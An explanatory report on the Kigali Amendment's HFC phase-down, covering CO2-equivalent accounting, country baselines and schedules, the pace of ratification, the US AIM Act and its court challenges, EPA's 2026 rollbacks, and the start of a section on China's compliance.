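# How the HFC phase-down has been carried out since the Kigali Amendment

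## What did countries agree to in Kigali?

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to reduce the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), synthetic gases used mainly for cooling that warm the climate when they escape. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), an advocacy group, write in The Indian Express (2026) that the amendment is expected to prevent about 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 if every country fully implements it, citing a UN-backed scientific assessment.

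Most HFCs end up as refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of a room, a car or a supermarket freezer. Manufacturers also use them in insulating foam, aerosols and fire protection equipment. According to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) fact sheet, they came onto the market in the 1990s to replace two older families of gases, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which, unlike HFCs, damage the ozone layer. The parties to the ozone treaty therefore faced a climate problem that their own policy had made worse. They already had expert panels, a fund and a reporting system that covered the refrigerant industry, and they extended these to HFCs.

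### The unit of account

The limits are measured in tonnes of CO2-equivalent because a kilogram of one HFC can warm the climate many times more than a kilogram of another. The CO2-equivalent of a gas is its mass multiplied by its global warming potential (GWP), which is the heat that a given mass of the gas traps over a set period, here 100 years, relative to the heat that the same mass of carbon dioxide traps. The annexes to UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the legal text of the agreement, list a GWP of 675 for HFC-32, 1,430 for HFC-134a and 14,800 for HFC-23, a gas that forms mostly as an unwanted by-product in chemical plants.

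Many refrigerants are blends. R-404A, common in commercial refrigeration, consists by mass of 44 per cent HFC-125, 52 per cent HFC-143a and 4 per cent HFC-134a. The GWP of a blend is the average of its components' GWPs, weighted by mass, as UNEP's *Refrigerant Blends* explains:

0.44 × 3,500 + 0.52 × 4,470 + 0.04 × 1,430 = 3,921.6

One tonne of R-404A therefore counts as about 3,922 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

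Each country's limit applies to the sum of all its HFCs in this unit, and no single gas has its own cap. A country that gives up one tonne of R-404A can add almost six tonnes of HFC-32 without raising its total. Governments chose this "basket" so that countries could start with the uses that are cheapest to convert and keep some high-GWP gas where no good substitute exists. The agreement is called a "phase-down" because even the final limits allow 15 or 20 per cent of the starting quantity.

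The GWP values in the annexes come from the 2007 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and stay fixed until the parties adjust them. Scientists have since revised some of them. Refindustry's *Updated GWP values for HFCs*, a trade-press item that draws on a 2022 technical report, gives 3,820 for HFC-125, about 9 per cent above the treaty's 3,500. Fixed values keep the accounts comparable from year to year, but the tonnes recorded under the treaty don't quite reflect the best current estimates of warming.

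### Why a limit on consumption is not a limit on emissions

UNEP's *Article 1* defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Production is the amount of a gas that a country makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved methods and minus the amount used up entirely as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled gas does not count as production. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes gas inside a manufactured product, so importing air conditioners already filled with gas adds nothing to a country's consumption. That gas counts toward the consumption of the country where the air conditioners were filled, even though it will leak where they are used.

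Consumption measures how much new gas enters a market in a year. It does not measure how much escapes, which can happen decades later. As a hypothetical example, suppose a supermarket fills a new cooling system with 100 kilograms of R-404A, a tenth of the charge leaks out each year, and a technician replaces it with new gas. In the first year, the filling adds 392 tonnes of CO2-equivalent to consumption, while about 39 tonnes escape. In each later year of the system's life, about 39 tonnes leak out and the top-up adds the same amount to consumption. When the owner scraps the system and nobody recovers the gas, 392 tonnes escape in a year when the system adds nothing to consumption. If the technician had used recycled gas for the top-ups, recorded consumption would have been lower but the leaks would have been the same.

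The IPCC guidelines for countries' greenhouse gas inventories, by contrast, cover refrigerant emissions from container handling, the charging of new equipment, leaks during the equipment's life and its disposal.

A limit on consumption restrains emissions over several decades, because gas that is never made cannot leak, but it does little about the gas already in equipment. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *National Plans for Lifecycle Refrigerant Management* (2026), a guide for developing countries, describes large volumes of HFCs and older ozone-depleting gases in existing equipment, with millions of units close to the end of their useful life. IGSD's *The 90 Billion ton Opportunity* (2023) estimates that better handling of refrigerants could prevent emissions worldwide of 61 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent by mid-century and 91 billion by 2100. IGSD campaigns for such measures and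 calls its report a first attempt, so these figures are best taken as order-of-magnitude estimates. Old gas can be recovered, reused or destroyed, but the amendment sets no binding target for any of these.

### Baselines and schedules

Each country's limit is a percentage of its baseline, a reference quantity that combines past HFC use with part of its allowance for the older HCFCs:

Baseline = average yearly HFC consumption over three set years + a fixed share of the country's HCFC baseline, all in CO2-equivalent

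The HCFC share allows for equipment that still ran on HCFCs in the reference years and might later switch to HFCs. Countries that make HFCs also have a production limit, with the same percentages and the same kind of baseline.

The parties fall into four groups. Developing countries, called Article 5 parties in the treaty, have later deadlines. Most of them, including China, are in Group 1. UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted alongside the amendment, places ten developing countries in Group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The same decision gives five countries a slightly less strict version of the developed-country schedule.

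| Group | HFC reference years, plus share of HCFC baseline | Limit as a percentage of baseline (first year it applies) |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013, plus 15% | 90 (2019), 60 (2024), 30 (2029), 20 (2034), 15 (2036) |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013, plus 25% | 95 (2020), 65 (2025), 30 (2029), 20 (2034), 15 (2036) |
| Article 5, Group 1 | 2020–2022, plus 65% | 100 (2024), 90 (2029), 70 (2035), 50 (2040), 20 (2045) |
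| Article 5, Group 2 | 2024–2026, plus 65% | 100 (2028), 90 (2032), 80 (2037), 70 (2042), 15 (2047) |

The first step for developing countries is a freeze at the baseline, which can be well above their actual consumption. Take a hypothetical Group 1 country that consumed 10 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year in HFCs during 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 8 million. Its HFC baseline is 10 + 0.65 × 8, or 15.2 million tonnes, so it can increase its HFC consumption by about half under the freeze. The 10 per cent cut in 2029 lowers its limit to about 13.7 million tonnes and the 2035 cut lowers it to about 10.6 million, both still above its 2020–2022 consumption. It does not have to consume less than it did in those years until 2040, when the limit falls to 7.6 million. A country with few HCFCs to replace has far less room for growth, so the same percentage cuts can require it to reduce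 its consumption earlier.

When governments met in Kigali, developed countries' reference years had already passed, but those of developing countries were still ahead. A developing country that consumed more HFCs in those years would get a higher limit for the next two decades. The COVID-19 pandemic fell in the Group 1 reference years and reduced the consumption on which some countries' limits would be based. In 2023 the parties took a decision on the pandemic's effects on certain countries' baselines.

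Decision XXVIII/2 also lets 34 listed countries with very hot climates exempt certain types of air conditioner from the schedule where no suitable alternative exists, initially for four years from the date of their freeze. It left open a two-year delay to Group 2's 2028 freeze, pending a review of the available technology.

### The separate duty on HFC-23

A limit on consumption is a poor way to control HFC-23, which factories produce unintentionally and can vent into the air. The gas is mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22, an older refrigerant that chemical companies now make largely as a raw material for fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick coatings and cable insulation. Because raw-material use does not count as production, the phase-out of HCFCs does not stop this manufacture or the HFC-23 it creates.

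The amendment therefore separately requires any party with plants that make HCFCs or HFCs to ensure that the HFC-23 from each plant is "destroyed to the extent practicable". This must be done in the same twelve-month period in which the HFC-23 is generated, using technology the parties have approved. What counts as "practicable" is open to argument. The duty has applied since 1 January 2020 or, for a country that joined later, from the ninetieth day after it deposited its ratification. Developing countries have no grace period for this duty, unlike on the main schedules, but Decision XXVIII/2 makes their costs of reducing HFC-23 emissions eligible for support from the treaty's fund. One tonne of vented HFC-23 causes almost as much warming as four tonnes of R-404A.

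### How the parties check one another

Most of the machinery for checking compliance is older than the amendment, and governments adapted it to HFCs.

- **Licensing.** Each party must run a system of licences for imports and exports of HFCs, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed, so that customs officers can tell lawful cargo from smuggled.
- **Annual reports.** Under Article 7 of the Protocol each party sends the treaty's secretariat yearly figures for its production, imports and exports, along with the HFC-23 emissions of each plant.
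- **The non-compliance procedure.** Under UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)*, a party that doubts another's conduct can write to the secretariat with corroborating information, and an Implementation Committee of ten elected parties examines such cases and makes recommendations to the yearly Meeting of the Parties, which decides.
- **The Multilateral Fund.** Developed countries pay into this fund, which has met developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance since the early 1990s, from the conversion of factories to the training of customs officers.

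The system relies on figures that countries report themselves, though the Implementation Committee examines them. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* records that when Armenia asked to revise its HFC data for 2020–2022, the years that set its baseline, the committee found the supporting information insufficient. But this was a check of documents, so a wrong figure could still pass if its paperwork was in order.

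Penalties have been rare. UNEP's *Non-compliance Procedure*, a summary of the committee's work, emphasizes encouraging full compliance and includes help for the country concerned among the possible measures. The parties first suspended a country's trading rights under the treaty in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trade in HCFCs, according to *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. That case concerned the older gases, not HFCs.

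A government that says it is carrying out the Kigali Amendment may mean any of four things, and it can achieve one without the next. It may have ratified the amendment. It may be reporting its yearly figures, which can be late, incomplete or wrong. It may be keeping its reported consumption below its limit, which a developing country with a high baseline can do for years while its use of HFCs grows. Or it may have reduced its HFC emissions. Those emissions depend on leaks from old equipment, venting from chemical plants and gas imported without a licence, but the amendment requires countries to report emissions only of HFC-23, plant by plant.

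## How quickly did countries ratify the amendment?

The Kigali Amendment, agreed on 15 October 2016, binds only the countries that ratify it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that an amendment to the Montreal Protocol needs ratification, whereas an adjustment, which changes the schedule for a gas already under control, takes effect automatically. Governments needed an amendment because the treaty did not yet control HFCs. To ratify it, each government had to obtain whatever approval its own law requires and deposit a document with the United Nations. For countries that joined after the amendment was in force, it takes effect on the ninetieth day after the deposit.

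By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report that cites the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The first ratifications came quickly by the Protocol's standards, but the countries that use most of the HFCs took between four and a half and six years to ratify.

### From the first ratification to the 176th

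Mali ratified first, on 31 March 2017. The amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and it passed that number on 17 November 2017, 13 months after adoption, when Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago deposited their documents. It took effect on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed. By then 65 parties had joined.

The yearly totals below come from the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) and from later announcements.

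| Year | New parties | Total at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 23 |
| 2018 | 42 | 65 |
| 2019 | 26 | 91 |
| 2020 | 21 | 112 |
| 2021 | 17 | 129 |
| 2022 | 17 | 146 |
| 2023 | 9 | 155 |
| 2024 | 8 | 163 |
| 2025 | 9 | 172 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 4 | 176 |

Ratifications peaked in the year before the amendment took effect, and there have been fewer than ten a year since 2023. The total had reached 155 by late October 2023. It was 160 on 1 November 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024), and 169 a year later. Madagascar became the 174th party on 10 August 2026.

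At the 2024 meeting, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, Megumi Seki, urged the remaining countries to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026. Kuwait, Oman and Papua New Guinea joined within two weeks of her call, but 23 parties had still not joined by the anniversary.

### How much of the world's HFC use was covered?

A count of parties gives Samoa the same weight as China. Samoa, which ratified in March 2018, reported HFC consumption of 28,660 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). China consumed 769.4 million tonnes in 2023, according to HVAC&R News' *China's HFC emissions on the rise*. That is about 27,000 times Samoa's figure.

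According to IGSD's *China HFC-23 policy brief* (2024), China joined on 17 June 2021 as the 122nd party, and the amendment took effect there on 15 September. India followed as the 126th party on 27 September 2021, and the United States became the 140th on 31 October 2022.

These countries' shares of world HFC consumption can only be rough estimates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the tenth anniversary, puts world HFC emissions in 2020 at 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Consumption exceeds emissions while the stock of cooling equipment grows, because more new gas goes into the equipment than leaks out, so a plausible range for world consumption in 2023 is 1.5 to 2 billion tonnes. On that assumption, China accounted for 38 to 51 per cent. The United States, with a baseline of roughly 300 million tonnes, would account for another 15 to 20 per cent,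 leaving 29 to 47 per cent for all other countries.

| Point in time | Parties | Share of all parties | Rough share of world HFC consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force, 1 January 2019 | 65 | 33% | Well under half |
| Day before China joined | 121 | 61% | Under half |
| After China joined | 122 | 62% | At most 80 to 85% |
| After the United States joined | 140 | 71% | Nearly all the largest users |

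These shares are based on recent consumption figures applied to earlier dates and on a guess at the world total, so only their broad order is reliable. Still, China's ratification probably brought more HFC consumption under the amendment than the 121 ratifications before it. The early count also included a lot of overlap, because 23 of the 65 parties at entry into force were the European Union and its member states at the time, which were already covered by the EU's own HFC rules.

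Early ratifications covered an even smaller share of HFC production than of consumption. World production and consumption are about equal, so a net exporter such as China has a larger share of production than of consumption. Before June 2021, more than half of world HFC production probably took place in countries that had not ratified the amendment.

Countries could ratify the amendment years before their HFC limits took effect. From 2021, China had to report on HFCs, license trade in them and destroy HFC-23, but its first limit on consumption applied from 2024. India's applies from 2028. At the end of 2022, almost every large user except Saudi Arabia and South Korea had joined, but only developed countries had a numerical limit in force.

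### Was this fast for the Montreal Protocol?

Governments had amended the Protocol four times before, in London, Copenhagen, Montreal and Beijing, to add gases or controls on trade. Each of those amendments also needed 20 ratifications and had a planned starting date. If the twentieth ratification came late, the amendment took effect 90 days later, so its date of entry into force shows when it reached 20.

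| Amendment | Adopted | Planned start | Entered into force | Months from adoption to 20th ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 1990 | January 1992 | August 1992 | 22 |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | January 1994 | June 1994 | 16 |
| Montreal | September 1997 | January 1999 | November 1999 | 23 |
| Beijing | December 1999 | January 2001 | February 2002 | 24 |
| Kigali | October 2016 | January 2019 | January 2019 | 13 |

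Kigali reached the threshold of 20 ratifications sooner than any of the four earlier amendments and was the only one to start on its planned date. Two differences favoured Kigali, however. The Protocol had far fewer parties in the early 1990s, so 20 ratifications were harder to collect then. The negotiators in Kigali also allowed about 26 months between adoption and the planned start, compared with about 13 for Copenhagen and Beijing. Kigali took about as long to go from adoption to entry into force as London, Montreal and Beijing, and longer than Copenhagen.

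The Kigali Amendment had 173 parties in July 2026, while each of the earlier amendments had 197, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. This gap is weak evidence that countries ratified Kigali more slowly, because even the most recent earlier amendment, Beijing, had been open for ratification 17 years longer.

It is therefore fair to say that countries ratified quickly, judging by how soon the amendment reached the 20 ratifications it needed and by how many countries have joined. The claim is less accurate when judged by the amount of HFCs covered. China took four years and eight months to ratify, India almost five years and the United States just over six. Because the treaty is meant to shape investment in factories, it depends far more on those three countries than on the first 20 to ratify.

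### Why some countries hurried and others waited

Late deadlines gave many governments little reason to hurry. This is clearest in Group 2, the ten developing countries whose freeze begins in 2028. India joined in 2021, but the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan all ratified between April 2024 and October 2025, and the other three have yet to do so. A country's compliance dates stay the same whenever it joins, according to *Looking back on 2025* by the International Institute of Refrigeration, an intergovernmental body. But waiting spared these countries several years of reporting and licensing before any limit applied.

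Domestic law could speed up or slow down ratification. The United States needed a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify, which came almost two years after Congress passed a domestic HFC law, the AIM Act. Within the EU, common rules made a member state's own ratification less urgent. Italy joined in May 2022. Spain applied the amendment provisionally from January 2022 and ratified it in June 2023. Malta ratified only in 2025, though IIR notes that it had already been reporting its HFC data through the EU.

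Ratification also makes developing countries eligible for HFC project funding. Durwood Zaelke of IGSD, quoted in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10*, credits the Protocol's record partly to the longer timetables for these countries and the Multilateral Fund that supports them. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That averages about $1.9 million per country, which can matter to an ozone office with only a few staff and may help explain why so many low-income countries joined early. The amount is too small to have determined China's or India's decision to ratify.

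The Protocol usually puts pressure on countries that stay out by restricting trade. Article 4 requires parties to ban trade in controlled gases with non-parties, which would cut off a country without refrigerant factories from most of its suppliers. In the original Protocol, the ban on imports from non-parties began one year after the treaty took effect. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal* shows that the equivalent rules for HFCs start only on 1 January 2033, 14 years after the rest of the amendment.

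The amendment's ban on HFC trade with countries that have not ratified takes effect in the early 2030s. Until then, the amendment does not stop a Chinese or European producer from selling HFCs to those countries. All 176 parties joined before the ban took effect, so it can have influenced them only as a distant prospect. Its effect on ratification will be easier to judge once it applies and importers in the remaining countries can expect to lose access to legal supplies.

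### Who is still outside

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the amendment's 175 parties at the anniversary represented over 92 per cent of the world's population. None of the 22 countries still outside the amendment in November 2026 is a major producer of HFCs, but several have large or growing markets for air conditioning.

- **Group 2 developing countries:** Iran, Iraq and Qatar.
- **Countries on developed-country schedules:** Kazakhstan, Monaco, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.
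- **Other African countries:** Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan.
- **Other countries in Asia, the Middle East, the Caribbean and South America:** Afghanistan, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica, Myanmar, the State of Palestine, Suriname, Timor-Leste and Yemen.

War or political breakdown probably explains some of these absences. Hossein Shahbaz, who heads Iran's ozone office, said at the November 2026 meeting in Kigali that US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed ratification, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*. The attacks may explain the latest delay, but Iran could have ratified at any time since 2017. It also had less reason to hurry than most countries because its freeze does not start until 2028.

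### What joining changed for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia deposited its acceptance on 10 September 2025, almost nine years after the Kigali meeting, and the amendment took effect there on 9 December. The country was already bound by the Protocol's rules on older refrigerants. It now also has the amendment's duties on licensing, yearly reporting and HFC-23, and other parties can bring it before the Implementation Committee if it fails to meet any of them.

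Joining the amendment did not change the quantity of HFCs that Saudi Arabia may consume, because it has no limit until the Group 2 freeze in 2028. Its baseline depends on its average consumption from 2024 to 2026, and it joined before that period ended, so it had an incentive to consume more during its first year as a party. An extra 3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2026 would have raised the three-year average, and therefore the 2028 limit, by 1 million tonnes.

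Countries that ratify late on the developed-country schedule join after the limits have been lowered. Azerbaijan ratified on 24 November 2025, and when the amendment took effect there on 22 February 2026, the limit was already down to 60 per cent of baseline. That baseline is calculated from 2011 to 2013 figures, which the Ozone Secretariat still had not received in August, three months after they were due.

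## How did the United States cut HFCs before and after it ratified?

The United States began limiting HFCs ten months before it joined the Kigali Amendment. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, and since January 2022 companies have needed allowances from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to produce or import HFCs. The Senate voted on the amendment in September 2022. The Act follows the treaty's schedule for most developed countries, lowering the limit from 90 per cent of the baseline to 15 per cent in 2036.

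### Who wanted the AIM Act?

The Act came from a bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Senator Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware. Congress attached it to a year-end spending bill, which President Trump signed during his first term.

Manufacturers supported the Act largely because they expected to sell the replacements. AHRI's *Ratifying the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2023), a one-page brief from the trade association for makers of cooling and heating equipment, points out that American companies produce many of the HFC substitutes. A national limit on HFCs would create a market for these substitutes at home, and the treaty would create one abroad. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* cites a 2018 report that estimated the amendment would add 33,000 US manufacturing jobs by 2027, though the report came from the industry,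 which had an interest in a high number.

Environmental groups wanted the cuts for the sake of the climate. *Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment*, a commentary by the libertarian think tank CEI, describes how these groups and cooling companies lobbied together for several years. CEI opposed the treaty because it would restrict the supply of a widely used product at consumers' expense, in its view.

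### The three parts of the Act

The first part of the Act limits how much HFC companies may produce and consume in total. The second part restricts the use of HFCs in particular kinds of equipment. EPA carries out the second part mainly through its 2023 Technology Transitions Rule, which sets a maximum GWP for the refrigerant in new equipment such as supermarket cooling systems.

The third part covers gas that is already in equipment. Mondaq's *New Year, New Deadlines* (2026), a legal briefing, describes the duties that took effect on 1 January 2026 for appliances holding at least 15 pounds (6.8 kilograms) of refrigerant with a GWP above 53. Operators generally have to calculate an appliance's leak rate each time a technician adds refrigerant, and they have to meet requirements for repairing leaks. EPA exempted home and light commercial air conditioning from the leak repair rules, so the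 rules apply mostly to larger systems, such as those in supermarkets and factories.

### How an importer gets and spends its allowances

According to the judges' opinions in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Walker and Pillard, 2023), EPA sets the total HFC limit for each year by multiplying the national baseline by that year's percentage, then issues allowances for that amount. Six kinds of user, including the military for critical missions, have priority. EPA divides the rest of the allowances among companies, which can trade them. It bases each company's portion on its market share in 2011–2019, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court.

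One allowance covers one tonne of CO2-equivalent. The national consumption baseline is roughly 300 million tonnes, so the 2024 limit of 60 per cent comes to about 180 million. Suppose that 170 million allowances remain after the priority users have received theirs, and that an importer has a 2 per cent market share:

0.02 × 170 million = 3.4 million allowances

If the company imports 500 tonnes of R-404A, a supermarket refrigerant with a GWP of 3,921.6, it uses about 1.96 million allowances. The remaining 1.44 million would cover about 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a. To import more, it has to buy allowances from another company.

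For blends, EPA counts only the HFCs that the Act lists. R-410A, long the standard refrigerant in American home air conditioners, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, and each tonne uses about 2,088 allowances. A tonne of R-454B, one of its replacements, uses about 465, because it is 69 per cent HFC-32 and the rest is a chemical that the Act does not list. A company could therefore import more than four times as much R-454B as R-410A with the same allowances.

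In 2024 the limit on allowances fell from 90 to 60 per cent of the baseline, which cut the supply by a third. This step is often called a 40 per cent cut because the new limit is 40 per cent below the baseline. The limit will halve to 30 per cent in 2029. If EPA kept the same method, the importer in the example would then receive about 1.7 million allowances, too few for its 500 tonnes of R-404A.

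These are legal limits, and actual consumption can be lower. Indirect evidence suggests that the limit now constrains the market. Companies have gone to court over how EPA divides the allowances, which they would be unlikely to do if allowances were plentiful. Trade groups quoted by HARDI (2026), the association of refrigerant and equipment distributors, also cite an EPA projection that looser equipment rules will raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029. Extra demand from the looser rules would raise prices much less if companies had many unused allowances.

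### What the courts struck down and what they upheld

In its 2021 rule setting up the programme, EPA banned disposable refrigerant cylinders and required a QR code on every HFC container so that inspectors and buyers could trace the gas to a lawful source. ACHR News' *Court Scraps EPA Cylinder Rule* reports that the agency meant the tracking system to guard against smuggling, which becomes more profitable as the legal supply shrinks. Distributors, contractors and a cylinder manufacturer sued, although much of the industry supported the phase-down itself.

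In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down both requirements. EPA had relied on a sentence in the Act that requires it to "ensure" that production and consumption stay within the yearly limit. Walker, writing for the majority, read that sentence as a formula for calculating the limit and concluded that it gave EPA no power to regulate containers. He thought Congress was unlikely to have hidden such a power there, since estimates of the cost of the cylinder rule alone ranged from $441 million to $2 billion. Pillard dissented on this point, arguing that Congress had authorized EPA to adopt measures it found necessary to achieve the phase-down.

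The ruling left the limits intact but removed the main tool for tracing a cylinder after it had entered the country. Enforcement now depends more on border checks and company records. Federal prosecutors brought the first criminal case under the Act in March 2024, charging a San Diego man with smuggling HFCs from Mexico and selling them online.

Choice Refrigerants, which makes an HFC blend abroad and imports it, also argued in the 2023 case that the Act did not cover HFCs once they were part of a blend. The judges disagreed because blending does not change the HFC molecules. If Choice had won on this point, importers could have avoided the limit by mixing their gases before shipping them.

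Choice's other argument could have undone the whole allowance system if it had succeeded. Under the US Constitution, Congress may not hand its power to make laws to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions. Choice claimed that the Act gave EPA no such guidance on who should receive most of the allowances. In 2023, the court refused to consider the argument because the company had not first raised it with EPA.

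Choice challenged EPA again over its allocation rule for 2024–2028, and another company, IGas, challenged the agency's decision to leave 2020 out of the market-share calculation. In August 2025 a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims and found that the Act gave EPA enough guidance, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds U.S. EPA's HFC Cap-and-Trade Program Under AIM Act* (2025). The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that on 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Choice's appeal. The allocation method therefore stands until the end of 2028, and EPA will need to decide how to divide the much smaller total for 2029.

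### The Senate vote and the clause about China

President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate on 16 November 2021. The Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. Every Democrat present voted in favour, along with 21 Republicans. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, supported ratification mainly for economic reasons. He argued that it would protect American exports and keep the country from becoming a "dumping ground for China's outdated products" (Office of Sen. John Kennedy, *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage*, 2022).

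Many senators objected to the later deadlines and access to funding that China has as a developing country under the treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*, an earlier text of the resolution, did not mention China. Just before the final vote, senators voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration that China is not a developing country. They also required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the treaty's list of developing countries before the treaty's meeting in autumn 2023. Carper credited the change to Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, two Republicans who then voted against ratification.

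President Biden signed the document of ratification on 26 October 2022, and the United States deposited it five days later. The amendment took effect for the country on 29 January 2023.

The US proposal to reclassify China reached the agenda in October 2023 but made little progress. According to IISD's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023), China asked the parties to delete the item. The American delegate replied that the parties had reclassified countries before and that blocking the item on procedural grounds would set a bad precedent. The co-chair kept it on the agenda in brackets while the two sides talked informally. China has kept its developing-country status and its later deadlines. The Senate had required the government only to make the proposal, so its failure did not affect the US ratification.

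### What EPA loosened in 2026

On 21 May 2026, EPA relaxed several of the equipment limits in the 2023 rule. The main changes below come from EPA's fact sheet on the decision, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), and the start dates come from National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026).

| Equipment | Under the 2023 rule | After the 2026 revision |
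|---|---|---|
| New supermarket systems | GWP of at most 150 or 300, depending on the system | At most 1,400 from January 2027, then 150 or 300 from 2032 |
| New remote condensing units, used in smaller food shops | At most 150 or 300 | At most 1,400 from July 2026, then 150 or 300 from 2032 |
| New cold storage warehouses | At most 150 or 300 | At most 700 from July 2026, then 150 or 300 from 2032 |
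| Smaller cooling equipment for making computer chips | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
| Home and light commercial air conditioners with a GWP above 700, made or imported before 2025 | No installation from January 2026 | Installation allowed until stocks run out |

R-404A's GWP is still too high for new supermarket systems, but supermarkets can now choose refrigerants with several times the GWP that the 2023 rule would have allowed. A system installed with one of them in 2031 could need top-ups of the same refrigerant for many years.

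EPA argued that the old deadlines were unrealistic and that grocery stores could not have afforded the equipment. Food retailers had complained about costs and a shortage of alternatives, and a chip industry association had sued over its deadlines. HARDI countered that the commercial refrigeration limits had not yet taken effect when EPA proposed the change, so they could not have raised grocery prices. HARDI's argument is a good answer to claims about past prices, but it does not settle how much the limits would have cost retailers later.

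EPA's fact sheet estimates modest savings of $976 million from 2026 to 2050, or about $3 per US resident over the whole period. The administration's announcement claimed more than $2.4 billion, or about $7 per resident. According to the trade columnist Resnick in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff*, the agency estimates that the delays will add 68.1 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions over the same years. That averages 2.7 million tonnes a year, about 1.5 per cent of the current national limit on consumption.

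Parts of the old alliance reunited to oppose EPA's revision. HARDI and two contractors' associations announced a legal challenge on 25 June, though they welcomed the change for home air conditioners. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed its *Petition for Review* (2026) on 20 July, and several state attorneys general also sued. Stephen Yurek, the head of AHRI, said in Common Dreams' *They're Called 'Super Pollutants'* that the rule "works against basic supply and demand". EPA is letting supermarkets use more potent gases for longer, but the Act still reduces the total supply. The extra gas for supermarkets will therefore have to come from recycled stocks or from what other users would have bought, including households with older air conditioners.

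The fact sheet contains no change to the allowance schedule. Congress wrote the yearly percentages into the Act, so EPA cannot raise them with a new rule. The agency has more freedom over the other two parts. Mondaq (2026) reports that EPA has also proposed to exempt refrigerated transport from the leak rules and plans to reconsider those rules more broadly.

### Did ratification add anything?

Ratification changed very little inside the United States, and the 2024 cut would have happened without it. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who voted for ratification, told the Senate that it gave EPA no new authority and that the AIM Act already provided all the powers the country needed (Capito, 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*). The Senate also declared that the amendment is "not self-executing", meaning it takes effect in domestic law only through legislation such as the AIM Act.

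But the amendment had influenced American law well before the United States ratified it. Congress adopted the schedule governments had negotiated in Kigali and a nearly identical list of gases. AHRI describes the Act as a way to enable the amendment to be carried out. Without the 2016 agreement, Congress might still have limited HFCs, but probably not by the same amounts on the same dates.

Ratification had mostly international effects. The United States now has a treaty obligation to the other parties to cut HFCs. It must report its HFC figures to them and can face the Implementation Committee if it exceeds its limit. Its exporters will also avoid the ban on HFC trade with non-parties that starts in 2033. If Congress repealed the AIM Act, the international obligation would remain unless the government also withdrew from the treaty. This could make repeal less attractive, but nobody has tested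 it. The United States was still a party in November 2026.

The Kigali Amendment did not prevent the 2026 revision, because it limits a country's total consumption and leaves equipment rules to each government. EPA could loosen those rules as long as total consumption stayed within the limit. So far, the strongest protection for that limit has been the AIM Act's table of percentages, which only Congress can relax.

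## Has China kept to its HFC quotas and the 2024 freeze?

By its own figures, China kept well within its first limits under the Kigali Amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it reported HFC production 32 per cent below its baseline and consumption 37 per cent below in 2024, the year its freeze began. But the baseline was so high that staying below it is weak evidence that the treaty held production down. China's own quotas were probably tighter than the treaty limit, and they seem to have restricted the supply of at least some gases. Production and consumption figures do not show whether China's emissions fell.

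### How much of the world's HFCs does China make?

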